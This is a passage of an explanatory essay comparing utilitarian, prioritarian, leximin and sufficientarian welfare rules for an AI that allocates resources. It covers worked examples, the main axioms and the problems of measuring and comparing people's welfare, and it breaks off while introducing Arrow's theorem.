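# Utilitarian, prioritarian, leximin and sufficientarian rules for an AI that allocates resources

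## What a social welfare function takes in and what it returns

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how well off each person in them ends up. It comes from welfare economics, and economists use it to compare tax schedules, climate policies and health programmes. The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest total welfare. The prioritarian rule also adds up people's welfare, but it first adjusts each person's welfare so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Leximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. The sufficientarian rule gives priority to bringing people up to the threshold of having enough.

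Software now allocates many scarce resources in real time, so engineers have to choose such a rule whether or not they think of it that way. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives road space, water rights, grid capacity and user attention as examples, and notes that industry convention mostly determines who gets what. The same is true of an AI system that distributes resources, where someone has to choose a rule that the system can run.

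All four are end-state rules, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) used in *Distributive Justice* for principles that judge a distribution purely by who ends up with what. He contrasted them with historical principles, under which the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. He classed all of welfare economics as end-state and meant this as a criticism.

### From possible allocations to one choice

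Suppose a system has 12 units of some good to share among four people. The good can be split into any fraction of a unit, and nobody's benefit per unit falls as they receive more.

| Person | Starting welfare | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 |
| Cho | 9 | 2 |
| Dee | 20 | 3 |

A welfare of 10 counts as enough. The worse off someone in this group is, the less good a unit does them, and this causes most of the disagreement between the rules.

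The procedure starts with the possible allocations, each of which fixes how many units each person gets. For example, one allocation might give everyone 3 units, while another gives Ana and Ben 6 each and the others none. Real policies are harder to describe. Adler (2024), in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, points out that nobody, even with a computer, can fully describe a possible state of the world. Analysts therefore use simplified outcomes, each of which lists every person's attributes, such as income, health and leisure.

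A welfare measure then turns each person's bundle into a number, and the outcome becomes a list of numbers. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq 2021) builds such a measure from a person's attributes and preferences. Making the numbers comparable between people is a large problem of its own. In the example, the table supplies the numbers. Giving each person three units produces (3.5, 9, 15, 29), in the order Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee. Splitting everything between Ana and Ben produces (5, 12, 9, 20).

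A social welfare function compares two lists of well-being levels and ranks one higher or ranks them equal. It must be able to compare every pair, and its rankings must be transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C), so that all the lists fall into one order. The allocations are ranked in the same order as their lists, and the system picks the one at the top. If an action could lead to several outcomes, the system also needs a way to weigh their probabilities, which Adler treats as a separate component.

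### The formulas

Write w₁, w₂, … wₙ for the welfare numbers of n people. Adler gives the first three rules as follows.

- Utilitarian: choose the largest w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
- Prioritarian: choose the largest g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a continuous curve that always rises but gets flatter as it goes (strictly increasing and strictly concave).
- Leximin: sort each list from lowest to highest and find the first position at which the two differ. The list with the higher number there ranks higher. Two lists with the same numbers in a different order tie.

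The sufficientarian rule needs a threshold, t. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) grades each person 1 for enough or 0 for not enough, then derives the rankings from the grades. The headcount version ranks outcomes by the number of people with w ≥ t. The shortfall version adds up how far each person falls below t and ranks the smallest total highest. The paper measures that distance on a grid of capability levels; on a single welfare scale, it is t − w for anyone below t and zero for everyone else.

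Here is how the rules score the two sample allocations, with the square root as the prioritarian curve.

| Rule | 3 units each | 6 to Ana, 6 to Ben | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 56.5 | 46 | 3 each |
| Prioritarian (√w) | 14.13 | 13.17 | 3 each |
| Leximin | lowest is 3.5 | lowest is 5 | Ana and Ben |
| Headcount (t = 10) | 2 people | 2 people | tie |
| Shortfall (t = 10) | 7.5 | 6 | Ana and Ben |

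Neither allocation is the best available under any of the rules. The prioritarian ranking depends on the curve g. With g(w) = −1/w, which flattens faster, the split between Ana and Ben ranks higher, so "prioritarian" refers to a family of rules.

Every rule in the table except leximin applies a single function to each person's welfare number and adds up the results. The utilitarian function leaves the number unchanged, and the prioritarian function rises less and less steeply as welfare increases. The headcount function jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, while the shortfall function rises in a straight line to the threshold and then stays flat. The differences between rules can disappear when the welfare numbers are crude. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023), a paper in economic theory, points out that if welfare can only be 0 or 1, leximin and the sufficientarian ranking both maximise the number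 of people at 1.

Engineers already use formulas of this kind, often without using these names. Hall and colleagues describe a power line that cannot carry all the solar output of the households on it, so the operator has to cut some of them back. Published approaches to this problem produce different cuts on the same grid. One minimises the total output lost, which is utilitarian if a lost unit hurts every household equally. Another minimises the largest loss that any one household bears. That is maximin, which considers only the worst-off person, whereas leximin would go on to the next. A third maximises the sum of the logarithms of what each household may still feed in. It has the prioritarian form, although Hall and colleagues derive it from John Nash's theory of bargaining.

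### The axioms, with two people at a time

Economists argue about these rules using axioms, which are conditions that the ranking must satisfy. These conditions look hard to reject in a simple case but rule out many possible rankings. Below, a pair such as (4, 7) gives the welfare of two people.

Under weak Pareto, one outcome ranks above another if everyone is better off in it, so (4, 7) ranks above (3, 6). Strong Pareto adds the case where someone gains and nobody loses, which puts (4, 7) above (4, 6). Under Pareto indifference, two outcomes tie if each person is equally well off in both. These conditions are mild, yet the headcount rule fails even weak Pareto. With a threshold of 10, nobody has enough in either (4, 7) or (3, 6), so the headcount is zero in both and the outcomes tie.

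Anonymity means that swapping which person holds which number doesn't change the ranking, so (4, 7) and (7, 4) tie. Nozick used almost the same case, comparing ten for me and five for you with five for me and ten for you, to show what end-state principles leave out. Hall and colleagues treat anonymity as optional because some systems give certain people priority in advance.

A rule is separable if people whose welfare is the same in both outcomes do not affect how it ranks those outcomes. Suppose one person has welfare 3 in one outcome and 4 in the other, while a second person's welfare stays the same. If the second person is at 9, maximin ranks the outcome with 4 higher. If the second person is at 2, the lowest welfare is 2 in both outcomes, so maximin returns a tie. Maximin is therefore not separable, because its ranking depends on the unaffected person's welfare. Leximin is separable because,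 after the tie at 2, it goes on to compare 3 with 4. Separability is very useful in practice, since a system using a separable rule can leave out everyone its decision does not affect. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) remark that one need not then worry much about exactly who belongs to the population, as long as it includes everyone affected.

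Continuity means that a tiny change in the numbers does not overturn a clear ranking. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (5.001, 6) above (5, 20), where the lowest number is smaller, but without the extra 0.001 it ranks (5, 20) above (5, 6), because 20 is greater than 6. Measurement errors of that size are common. Hall and colleagues note that a system with noisy inputs will still flip between options near a tie, but under a continuous rule those options are almost equally good.

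Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, is an improvement. So (6, 8) ranks above (4, 10). The utilitarian rule fails this principle because it ranks the two equally, since both add up to 14. Some authors, including d'Aspremont and Gevers, use a weaker version that only forbids ranking the result of the transfer lower, and the utilitarian rule satisfies it.

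Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, drops the requirement that the gain and the loss be equal. If the worse-off person gains any amount and the better-off person loses any amount but remains at least as well off as the other, the result ranks at least as high. So (4.1, 5) ranks at least as high as (4, 10), even though one person gains only 0.1 and the other loses 5. Leximin is the only rule here that meets this condition, and d'Aspremont and Gevers call the lack of a limit on how much one person can lose for another's gain controversial.

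| Axiom | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Leximin | Headcount | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Strong Pareto | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pigou-Dalton (strict) | no, ties | yes | yes | no, can rank lower | no, can tie |
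| Hammond equity | no | no | yes | no | no |

The shortfall rule fails Pareto for a different reason from the headcount rule. Its total stays at zero once everyone is above the threshold, even if some people gain more.

### Why an inequality index will not do

Designers who want a fair system often use an inequality index, which also takes a list of numbers and returns a score. Hall and colleagues test this idea with two people and two outcomes. The costs to the two people are (1, 2) in the first outcome and (3, 3) in the second, so the second is equal but leaves both people worse off.

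The Gini index adds up the gaps between all pairs of people, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by 2n² times the average, where n is the number of people. For (1, 2) the gaps add up to 2, the average is 1.5, and the index is 2 / (2 × 4 × 1.5) = 1/6. For (3, 3) the index is zero, which means perfect equality, so a system that minimises it chooses (3, 3). Other standard indices, including the Jain index and the coefficient of variation, rank the two distributions the same way.

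The headcount rule may tie two outcomes when one is better for everyone, but it never ranks the worse one higher, as an inequality index can. Adler builds the Pareto conditions into welfarism, the view that only people's welfare determines how good an outcome is. By that standard, an inequality index is not a welfare function, and strictly speaking, neither are the sufficientarian rules.

One can repair the Gini index by combining it with the average. Hall and colleagues use the formula average cost × (1 + γ × Gini), where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight on equality. At γ = 1, the outcome (1, 2) scores 1.75 and (3, 3) scores 3, so the formula favors (1, 2), which has the lower cost. But the formula is not separable, because whether it favors a change can depend on the welfare of someone the change doesn't affect. Translated into welfare for three people, the formula at γ = 1 gives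 the lowest number a weight of 5, the middle one 3 and the highest 1. Suppose a change raises one person from 4 to 6 and lowers another from 10 to 6. If the third person stays at 0, the weighted total rises from 22 to 24, but if the third person stays at 20, it falls from 70 to 68.

### The welfarism theorem and what it shuts out

A further axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare in those two. Designers can easily break it by accident, because many of them divide each person's figures by their range across the available options so that nobody's scale dominates. Hall and colleagues apply this to three options with costs x = (2, 4), y = (4, 2) and z = (3, 3). Both ranges are 2, and x and y tie with a total rescaled cost of 3. If only z changes, to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. The totals are then 4/3 for x and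 5/3 for y, so x wins, although nothing about x or y has changed. Anyone who can edit the list of options can therefore influence the result.

The welfarism theorem follows from this axiom, weak Pareto and continuity. If there are at least three outcomes and the rule must rank them whatever people's welfare numbers are, then a single continuous function of those numbers reproduces the whole ranking, and no other fact about the outcomes affects it.

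D'Aspremont and Gevers set out the proof, which is short. If each person is equally well off in two outcomes, then raising everyone in the first by a tiny amount makes it rank higher by weak Pareto. As that amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the first still ranks at least as high. The same argument works the other way round, so the two outcomes tie whatever else distinguishes them, which is Pareto indifference. Next, suppose x ranks above y and a third outcome has the same welfare list as x. The third outcome ties with x, so it ranks above y too, and by independence this ranking holds however the remaining outcomes change. Repeating the substitution extends the ranking to every pair of outcomes with those two lists. Without independence, Pareto indifference would still allow a rule that was utilitarian for one set of welfare figures and leximin for another.

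As stated, the theorem does not reach leximin or the headcount rule, which are not continuous, or the shortfall rule, which fails weak Pareto. D'Aspremont and Gevers also prove a version that assumes Pareto indifference directly and needs no continuity, and all four rules meet its conditions. (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the most famous result in this field, deals with the case where the inputs allow no comparison between people.)

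A social welfare function leaves out everything about an outcome that is not reflected in anyone's welfare, such as who earned what, who consented, who had been promised something and who stole. In Nozick's example, a thief's victims could have given him their property freely, which would have led to the same final holdings. If everyone's welfare is also the same, Pareto indifference makes the theft and the gift equally good. Nozick rejects the approach for this reason, since the mere possibility of a gift does not entitle the thief to what he took. A defender can answer that theft usually affects welfare through fear and lost trust, and that a good measure would include these effects. This answer covers many real cases, but not those where welfare is the same, which are the cases the objection is about.

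Another reply changes what the numbers measure. D'Aspremont and Gevers stress that they need not be utilities. They could summarise a person's life expectancy, opportunities, or what the person manages to do and be, and the mathematics would still work. But a complaint about how someone came by a share is not a fact about that person's condition, and it is hard to see how the number could include it and still measure how well off they are.

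Nozick's second worry applies to a system that allocates repeatedly. Suppose people start with the distribution the rule ranks highest, and a million of them each pay a basketball star 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up with $250,000, and the distribution no longer fits the rule. Restoring it requires stopping the payments or taking the money back, and Nozick concluded that no end-state principle can hold for long without continuous interference in people's lives.

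### Three meanings of "computable"

Whether an AI could compute one of these rules depends on three questions, and a rule may do well on one and badly on another.

The inputs to a social welfare function may be unavailable. Hall and colleagues note that designers usually do not know people's true costs, because people keep them private or misreport them when the allocation depends on the report. The designer then has to use an observable proxy for welfare and ask whether ranking by the proxy agrees with ranking by welfare itself. A sufficientarian rule also needs a threshold, and Basili and colleagues complain that the literature is remarkably unclear about who should choose it and how.

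Another question is whether a computer can find the best allocation in reasonable time. If the system hands out only whole units, there are 455 ways to divide all 12 among Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee, and a program can score each one. With 40 people, there are about 159 billion. Nobody would score all of those, and how much of that work a program can avoid depends on the rule and on how people's gains change with the units they receive.

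In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) propose using a social welfare function as the objective that a learning system is trained to maximise. Their objective multiplies each person's utility under the system's policy by a weight that the planner chooses, then averages the results over the population. With equal weights it is the utilitarian rule. Unequal weights can favour a poorer group, but a prioritarian rule requires a person's weight to shrink as that person becomes better off, and a weight that depends only on who the person is will not do this.

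Rosenfeld and Xu also interpret accuracy, the usual objective of machine learning, as an implicit welfare function in which everyone gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and everyone counts the same. They imagine a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they receive extra help. If the school selects students by that prediction, it aims for as many passes as possible and ignores who gets the help and how much passing would mean to them.

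The headcount rule shows why the three questions need separate answers. It takes little input, only whether each person has enough. But it is awkward as a training objective, because most systems learn by small adjustments, and the score stays flat while Ben climbs from 6 to 9, then jumps when he reaches 10.

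## How welfare is put on one scale for different people

The welfare table for Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee implies that Dee is better off than Ana and gains six times as much from a unit. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether anyone can know such things.

In *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) imagined two men, A with an income of £1,000 and B with twice that. If observers disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask him or watch what he buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from his income than B gets from his, asking won't help, because each may claim the larger satisfaction, and a blood test, Robbins wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction".

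Robbins was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that each extra pound matters less to a person the more he has, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. He replied that this follows only if rich and poor are equally capable of satisfaction. For purposes such as taxation, Western democracies assume they are, and he accepted that this was convenient. But he thought nobody could refute a visitor from a caste society who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one.

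*Values in Economic Science*, a study of how economists received the essay, reports that many resisted this view until 1939, when a school called the New Welfare Economics dropped welfare comparisons between people altogether. Robbins later called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender" in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted 1997). He claimed that such comparisons are value judgements, which governments may make but economists may not present as findings. An allocation system can't avoid such comparisons, so whoever builds it has to choose them and be ready to defend the choice.

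### When two lives are the same

Adler and Decancq start from the Same History Principle, which is hard to dispute. Under this principle, two people are equally well off if they have the same "history", meaning the same combination of attributes and preferences. If Isaac and Jules have the same income, the same health and the same preferences about both, no remaining difference could make one better off than the other.

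The principle also allows comparisons of gains between people. Suppose Stacey's life could improve by a larger or a smaller amount. If Thom's history before and after some change matches Stacey's before and after the smaller improvement, then her larger improvement is also larger than his.

Robbins's visitor could still object that he and a member of the lower caste have the same income and preferences but not the same satisfaction. If satisfaction is on the list of attributes, the two have different histories and the principle doesn't apply to them. If it isn't, applying the principle assumes that satisfaction doesn't matter separately. Adler and Decancq favour a view on which well-being depends on getting what one prefers, which gives them a reason to reject the visitor's claim. But that view is a value judgement, so the principle narrows Robbins's objection without refuting it.

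Under a second assumption, the Deference Principle, a person counts as better off with whichever bundle of attributes she prefers. This settles comparisons between people who have the same preferences, but not between people whose preferences differ. If Muriel prefers a long holiday to a higher salary and Nate prefers the salary, neither bundle is better for both, and a planner needs another method to tell which of them is better off.

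A planner who defers to people's preferences must also decide whose preferences to defer to, and in what form. Adler and Decancq mention Ann, whose preferences contradict each other, and Bob, who formed his from fake news. A planner can "launder" such preferences by replacing them with those the person would have if well informed and consistent. Some would also remove sadistic preferences. This matters for an AI that infers what people want from clicks and purchases, because these reflect unlaundered preferences. But the case for deference rests on people's autonomy, and correcting Bob's preferences replaces some of his judgement with that of whoever decides what counts as misinformation. Adler and Decancq require basic consistency but leave open how much further to go.

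### Equivalent income

Suppose Eva earns $30,000 a year and has chronic back pain, while Finn earns $22,000 and is healthy. The equivalent-income method sets a reference value for everything other than income, such as perfect health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with perfect health, she would find exactly as good as her present life. Eva would give up at most $12,000 a year to be rid of the pain, so her equivalent income is $18,000. Finn's is $22,000, because he is already healthy. Finn is therefore better off by this method, although he earns less.

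A system would need to know each person's income and health, and how each person trades one against the other. The main value judgement is the choice of reference. If the reference is Eva's back pain instead of perfect health, her equivalent income is $30,000. If Finn would want an extra $3,000 a year to put up with that pain, his equivalent income is $25,000, and Eva now counts as better off than him. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert defend perfect health as the reference because, if everyone were healthy, one could compare incomes without asking how much anyone cares about health. Leisure has no obvious best level, since people want different amounts of it, so some economists use each person's own ideal amount as the reference.

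A related measure, the money metric, is the smallest income that would buy a person something as good as what she has, at fixed reference prices. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1988 that a prioritarian planner who uses it can reject some transfers of goods from richer to poorer people. They concluded that the measure was flawed, while Fleurbaey and François Maniquet took the result as an argument for leximin, which approves all such transfers. Kristof Bosmans and colleagues later questioned whether a planner should approve them all, since a transfer can take something from a rich person who values it highly and give it to a poor person who hardly wants it.

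The method also leaves out how people feel about risk.

### Preferences over lotteries

Adler's preferred method, which builds on work by the economist John Harsanyi, uses people's choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is not unique, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant gives another function that describes the same choices, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

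Adler then makes two assumptions. The planner defers to each person's preferences about gambles over her own life. The planner is also neutral about risk in well-being itself, so an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being is exactly as good as no change. It follows that the welfare number of a bundle a for someone with preferences R is

w(a, R) = s × u(a) + t

where u is the person's utility function and s is positive. The planner chooses s and t separately for each set of preferences, and the choice matters a great deal. In Adler and Decancq's illustration, two people with different preferences have the same bundle. One choice of s and t gives them welfare 50 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 11.

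Adler suggests fixing s and t with two anchors, a low bundle scored 0 and a high bundle scored 1. The planner judges each bundle to be equally good for everyone, whatever their preferences. A person's welfare number is then the probability p at which she would be indifferent between her present life and a gamble that gives her the high bundle with probability p and the low bundle otherwise.

In this example, the low anchor is $10,000 in perfect health and the high anchor is $60,000 in perfect health, which the lottery gives with probability p. Finn's present life is worth a healthy $22,000 to him. If he only cares about the average payoff, he is indifferent between that life and the lottery when 60p + 10(1 − p) = 22, which gives p = 0.24. Eva is more cautious, and her utility for a healthy income of y thousand dollars is −1/y. Her present life is worth a healthy $18,000 to her, so p = (1/10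 − 1/18) / (1/10 − 1/60) = 0.53. The lottery method therefore ranks Eva above Finn, while equivalent income with perfect health as the reference ranks Finn above Eva.

The reversal comes from Eva's caution. She would not risk falling to $10,000 unless the odds of reaching $60,000 were better than even, and the method treats her reluctance as a sign that her life is already good. But raising the low anchor to $17,000 changes the scores to 0.08 for Eva and 0.12 for Finn, which puts Finn ahead again.

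| Measure | Eva | Finn | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | $22,000 | Eva |
| Equivalent income, reference perfect health | $18,000 | $22,000 | Finn |
| Equivalent income, reference back pain | $30,000 | $25,000 | Eva |
| Lottery, anchors $10,000 and $60,000 | 0.53 | 0.24 | Eva |
| Lottery, anchors $17,000 and $60,000 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Finn |

The two approaches disagree mainly over whether Eva's caution should count at all. Supporters of equivalent income argue that her actual life contains no gamble, so her attitude to gambles is irrelevant to how good that life is. Adler replies that people constantly choose under uncertainty and should be able to use a theory of well-being to work out which choice is prudent. He shows that a measure built only on people's rankings of risk-free outcomes can't always both match their choices between gambles and treat two gambles as equally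 good when they offer the same chances of the same levels of well-being.

If everyone had the same preferences over gambles, s and t would be the same for everyone and the choice of anchors would not affect any comparison. Many economic models assume this, as does a system that applies one utility curve to everybody's income. The assumption greatly reduces the data needed, but it treats Eva and Finn as equally cautious.

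In practice the two methods may agree more than this example suggests. Adler and Decancq report that, for about 20,000 people in a German survey, the equivalent-income and lottery measures were closer to each other than either was to income, an objective index or reported satisfaction. But they also report that the two measures differed substantially in a study of social progress in Russia between 1995 and 2005.

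### Life-satisfaction scales

Asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 is much cheaper than either method, and many governments already collect the answers. A planner who uses these ratings as welfare numbers assumes that a 7 means the same level of welfare for everyone and that each step on the scale is an equal change in welfare.

The first assumption fails if, for example, Finn is an optimist and reports 8 where Eva reports 6, even though both would rather have Eva's life. Adler and Decancq cite a 2015 study by Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, which found that the least satisfied people had higher spending, better health and nicer houses than the people with the lowest equivalent incomes. A system that gave priority to the least satisfied would therefore help a materially better-off group. Some economists instead use the ratings to estimate how people trade health against income,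 controlling for personality, and then calculate equivalent incomes from those estimates.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) try to correct the ratings themselves. They add calibration questions whose objective answer is the same for every respondent, so any difference in the answers must come from how people use the scale. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in scale use that correlated with demographics. Their correction gives each respondent two parameters, a "shifter" for where the person centres the scale and a "stretcher" for how widely the person spreads answers across it. Without the correction, differences in centring can change who appears worst off, and differences in spread can change whose gain appears largest, since someone who uses only half the range will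 report a two-point improvement as one point.

In the Unjournal's evaluation, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), two outside reviewers gave the paper very high marks. Their evaluation is provisional because a revised paper with new survey data is still to come.

People can also change how they use the scale over time. The forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives an example with assumed figures. Someone rates their life satisfaction as 5 before receiving help and 5.5 afterwards, but then looks back and rates the earlier state as 3. The measured gain is 0.5, but the real gain may be 2.5. A system that compared programmes by measured gains would underfund the programme that provided the help.

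Kaiser and Lepinteur examine the second assumption, equal steps, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026). They asked people in the US and UK to rate their lives and then to move sliders showing how far apart they had taken the points of the scale to be. Their index of uneven spacing is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range. The average was about 0.17 among people who passed the checks for attention and understanding, and about 36% of respondents said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other ways of measuring the spacing gave mostly similar or smaller figures.

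Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published economics papers on well-being. Plausibly uneven spacing between the points on the well-being scales could reverse the sign of about 25% of the estimates. Allowing any spacing that kept the points in order raised this to about 60%. Plausible spacing could reverse hardly any of the statistically significant estimates that the papers' conclusions rested on. So the scales are fairly reliable for telling whether something helps.

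They are less reliable for estimating the size of an effect, which an allocator needs to know. The estimated trade-off between unemployment and income varied substantially across plausible spacings of the points on the scale. Suppose one programme would raise ten people from 3 to 4 and another would raise twelve people from 7 to 8. If all steps are equal, the second does more good, by 12 to 10. If the step from 3 to 4 is 1.3 times the size of the others, the first does more good, by 13 to 12. That spacing scores only about 0.03 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index.

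They also found that personal characteristics explained very little of how unevenly people spaced the scale. The apparent conflict with Benjamin and colleagues arises because the two papers measure different things. Uneven spacing that varies at random will partly cancel out over a large population, though not when a system is choosing between two particular people. If some groups centre the scale higher than others, the difference doesn't cancel out, and those groups will look better off than they are.

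A planner must also decide how much each step on the scale should count. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between societies with different averages and spreads of life satisfaction, without knowing where in the distribution they would end up. The paper uses these choices to estimate how much utility people attach to each level. A planner can apply the resulting curve to raw ratings, but the choices reflect both caution about one's own position and dislike of inequality. If a prioritarian system then applies its own concave curve to the results, it may count concern for the worse off twice.

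### Objective lists and capabilities

Some philosophers deny that well-being depends on preferences or feelings. John Finnis argues that goods such as life, knowledge, play and friendship make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum look at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum's list includes bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment.

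Measures based on a weighted list of goods would be the easiest for an AI to supply with data, since it could use records of health, schooling or housing and would not need to know anyone's preferences. The choice of list and weights is a value judgement, and Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory for setting the weights. Most applied measures use simple averages, as the UN's Human Development Index does.

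The weights on income and health can easily decide who counts as better off. Suppose Eva scores 0.5 for income and 0.6 for health, and Finn scores 0.37 for income and 1 for health. With equal weights, Finn is ahead by 0.685 to 0.55. With 80% of the weight on income, Eva is ahead by 0.52 to 0.496.

Publishing each score separately, as in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, avoids the need to weight the scores but does not show how each person does across all of them. If half of a population is poor and half is ill, the scores are the same whether or not the poor and the ill are the same people.

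Objective measures can also rank a person as better off with a life she would not choose. They are attractive because someone with more of every good always counts as better off than someone with less, whatever either of them prefers. Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy proved in 2003 that this requirement, though it seems minimal, is in general incompatible with respecting people's preferences.

### Trying to avoid the comparison

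An engineer may instead rescale each person's figures so that 0 is their worst available outcome and 1 is their best. This looks neutral because everyone gets the same range.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, points out that no unique number represents a person's well-being, just as no unique number represents their mass. Switching everyone from kilograms to grams changes the numbers but not anyone's mass. Range normalisation is different because it gives each person a separate unit, whose size depends on which options are available.

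That is why changing only z broke the tie between x and y in the example from Hall and colleagues. Each person stood to lose 2 if the other's preferred option won. The new z, a very bad option that nobody was going to choose, made the second person's range twice as wide as the first's, so the second person's loss counted half as much as the first's.

The effect on the four-person example is worse. Across all the ways to divide the 12 units, Ana's welfare ranges from 2 to 8, Ben's from 6 to 18, Cho's from 9 to 33 and Dee's from 20 to 56. After rescaling, each unit is worth 1/12 to whoever gets it, so the utilitarian rule ranks every division that uses all the units equally. Rescaling also discards welfare levels. Dee with nothing has a welfare of 20 but scores 0, while Ana with everything has a welfare of 8 but scores 1. If a new regulation limits Dee to 6 units, her range halves and each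 unit she receives counts twice as much as anyone else's, so the utilitarian rule now gives her units first.

Another way to avoid comparing people is to use the median instead of the average. Economists often judge a policy by compensating variation, the amount of money one could take from a person after the change (or would have to give them) to leave them as well off as before. They usually average it across people, which treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, develop a justification for using the median, which needs no comparison of how strongly people feel. But the median doesn't reflect how much a minority loses. If a policy is worth $10 each to two people and costs a third $1,000, the median is a gain of $10, and it would still be $10 if the third person lost everything.

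### Estimating welfare by machine

No planner could interview everyone a large system affects, so researchers have begun to let language models answer on people's behalf. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) tested this for assigning each person a bundle of items, with the model judging which of two bundles the person would prefer. Even a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave useful results. Accuracy could suffer when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs, though newer models may do better. Eva's willingness to pay $12,000 to be rid of her pain is a trade-off of this kind.

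Models also have preferences of their own, a problem that better arithmetic would not remove. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses standard economic methods to estimate several models' preferences from their choices between risky portfolios. The models' attitudes to risk differed enough to produce different rankings of the same portfolios. If a system used a model to guess how cautious Eva is, the guess could partly reflect the model's own attitude to risk, and Eva's welfare number under the lottery method depends heavily on that guess.

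Agreement among several models would be a weak check. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable language models have similar utilities, as inferred from their choices. Several models could therefore agree about Eva because they share leanings, and only evidence from Eva herself could show whether they were right.

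## Which comparisons between people each rule needs

Few of these methods put everyone on exactly the same scale. A planner might know that Ana is worse off than Ben without knowing by how much, or that Dee gains more from a unit than Cho without knowing which has the better life. Some rules still work with such partial knowledge. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, advise engineers to first determine how far people's costs are comparable, then choose a rule that fits. Engineers who already know which rule they want can instead collect the data it requires.

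### Changing the scale without changing the facts

Whether one day is twice as warm as another depends on the temperature scale, because 20°C is twice 10°C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Which day is warmer is the same on both scales. Amartya Sen and other economists applied this test to welfare in the 1970s. A statement about people's welfare is meaningless if it is true on one acceptable scale and false on another that records the same facts. A rule must not depend on meaningless statements, so it must rank outcomes the same way on every acceptable scale. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call this requirement information invariance.

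The next step is to specify which scales are acceptable. In the table below, φ is any strictly increasing function and b is any positive number. A subscript i means that the function or number may differ from person to person.

| Class | Permitted change of scale | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | w → φᵢ(w) | Dee is better off with 3 units than with 2 |
| Cardinal non-comparability | w → aᵢ + bᵢw | Dee gains twice as much from 2 units as from 1 |
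| Ordinal level comparability | w → φ(w) | Dee is better off than Ana |
| Cardinal unit comparability | w → aᵢ + bw | A unit does Dee six times as much good as Ana |
| Cardinal full comparability | w → a + bw | All of the above |

The more changes a class permits, the less information the numbers carry and the fewer rules pass the test. Even under full comparability, it is meaningless to say that Dee, at 20, is ten times as well off as Ana, at 2, because adding 10 to everyone's number is allowed and changes the ratio to 30 to 12. Ratios of welfare levels require a scale with a meaningful zero point.

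The measures in the previous section fit into these classes. Utility functions inferred from choices between gambles are cardinal and non-comparable until the planner's two anchors make them fully comparable. Raw life-satisfaction ratings are non-comparable if each person has their own "shifter" (where they centre the scale) and "stretcher" (how much they stretch it). If people differ only in their shifters, gains are comparable but levels are not. If everyone uses the scale in the same way but its points are unevenly spaced, only levels are comparable.

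### No comparisons: Arrow's theorem and the Nash product

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered a planner who knows only how each person ranks the outcomes. He proved that only a dictatorship works for every combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a dictatorship, the same person's preference decides every case.

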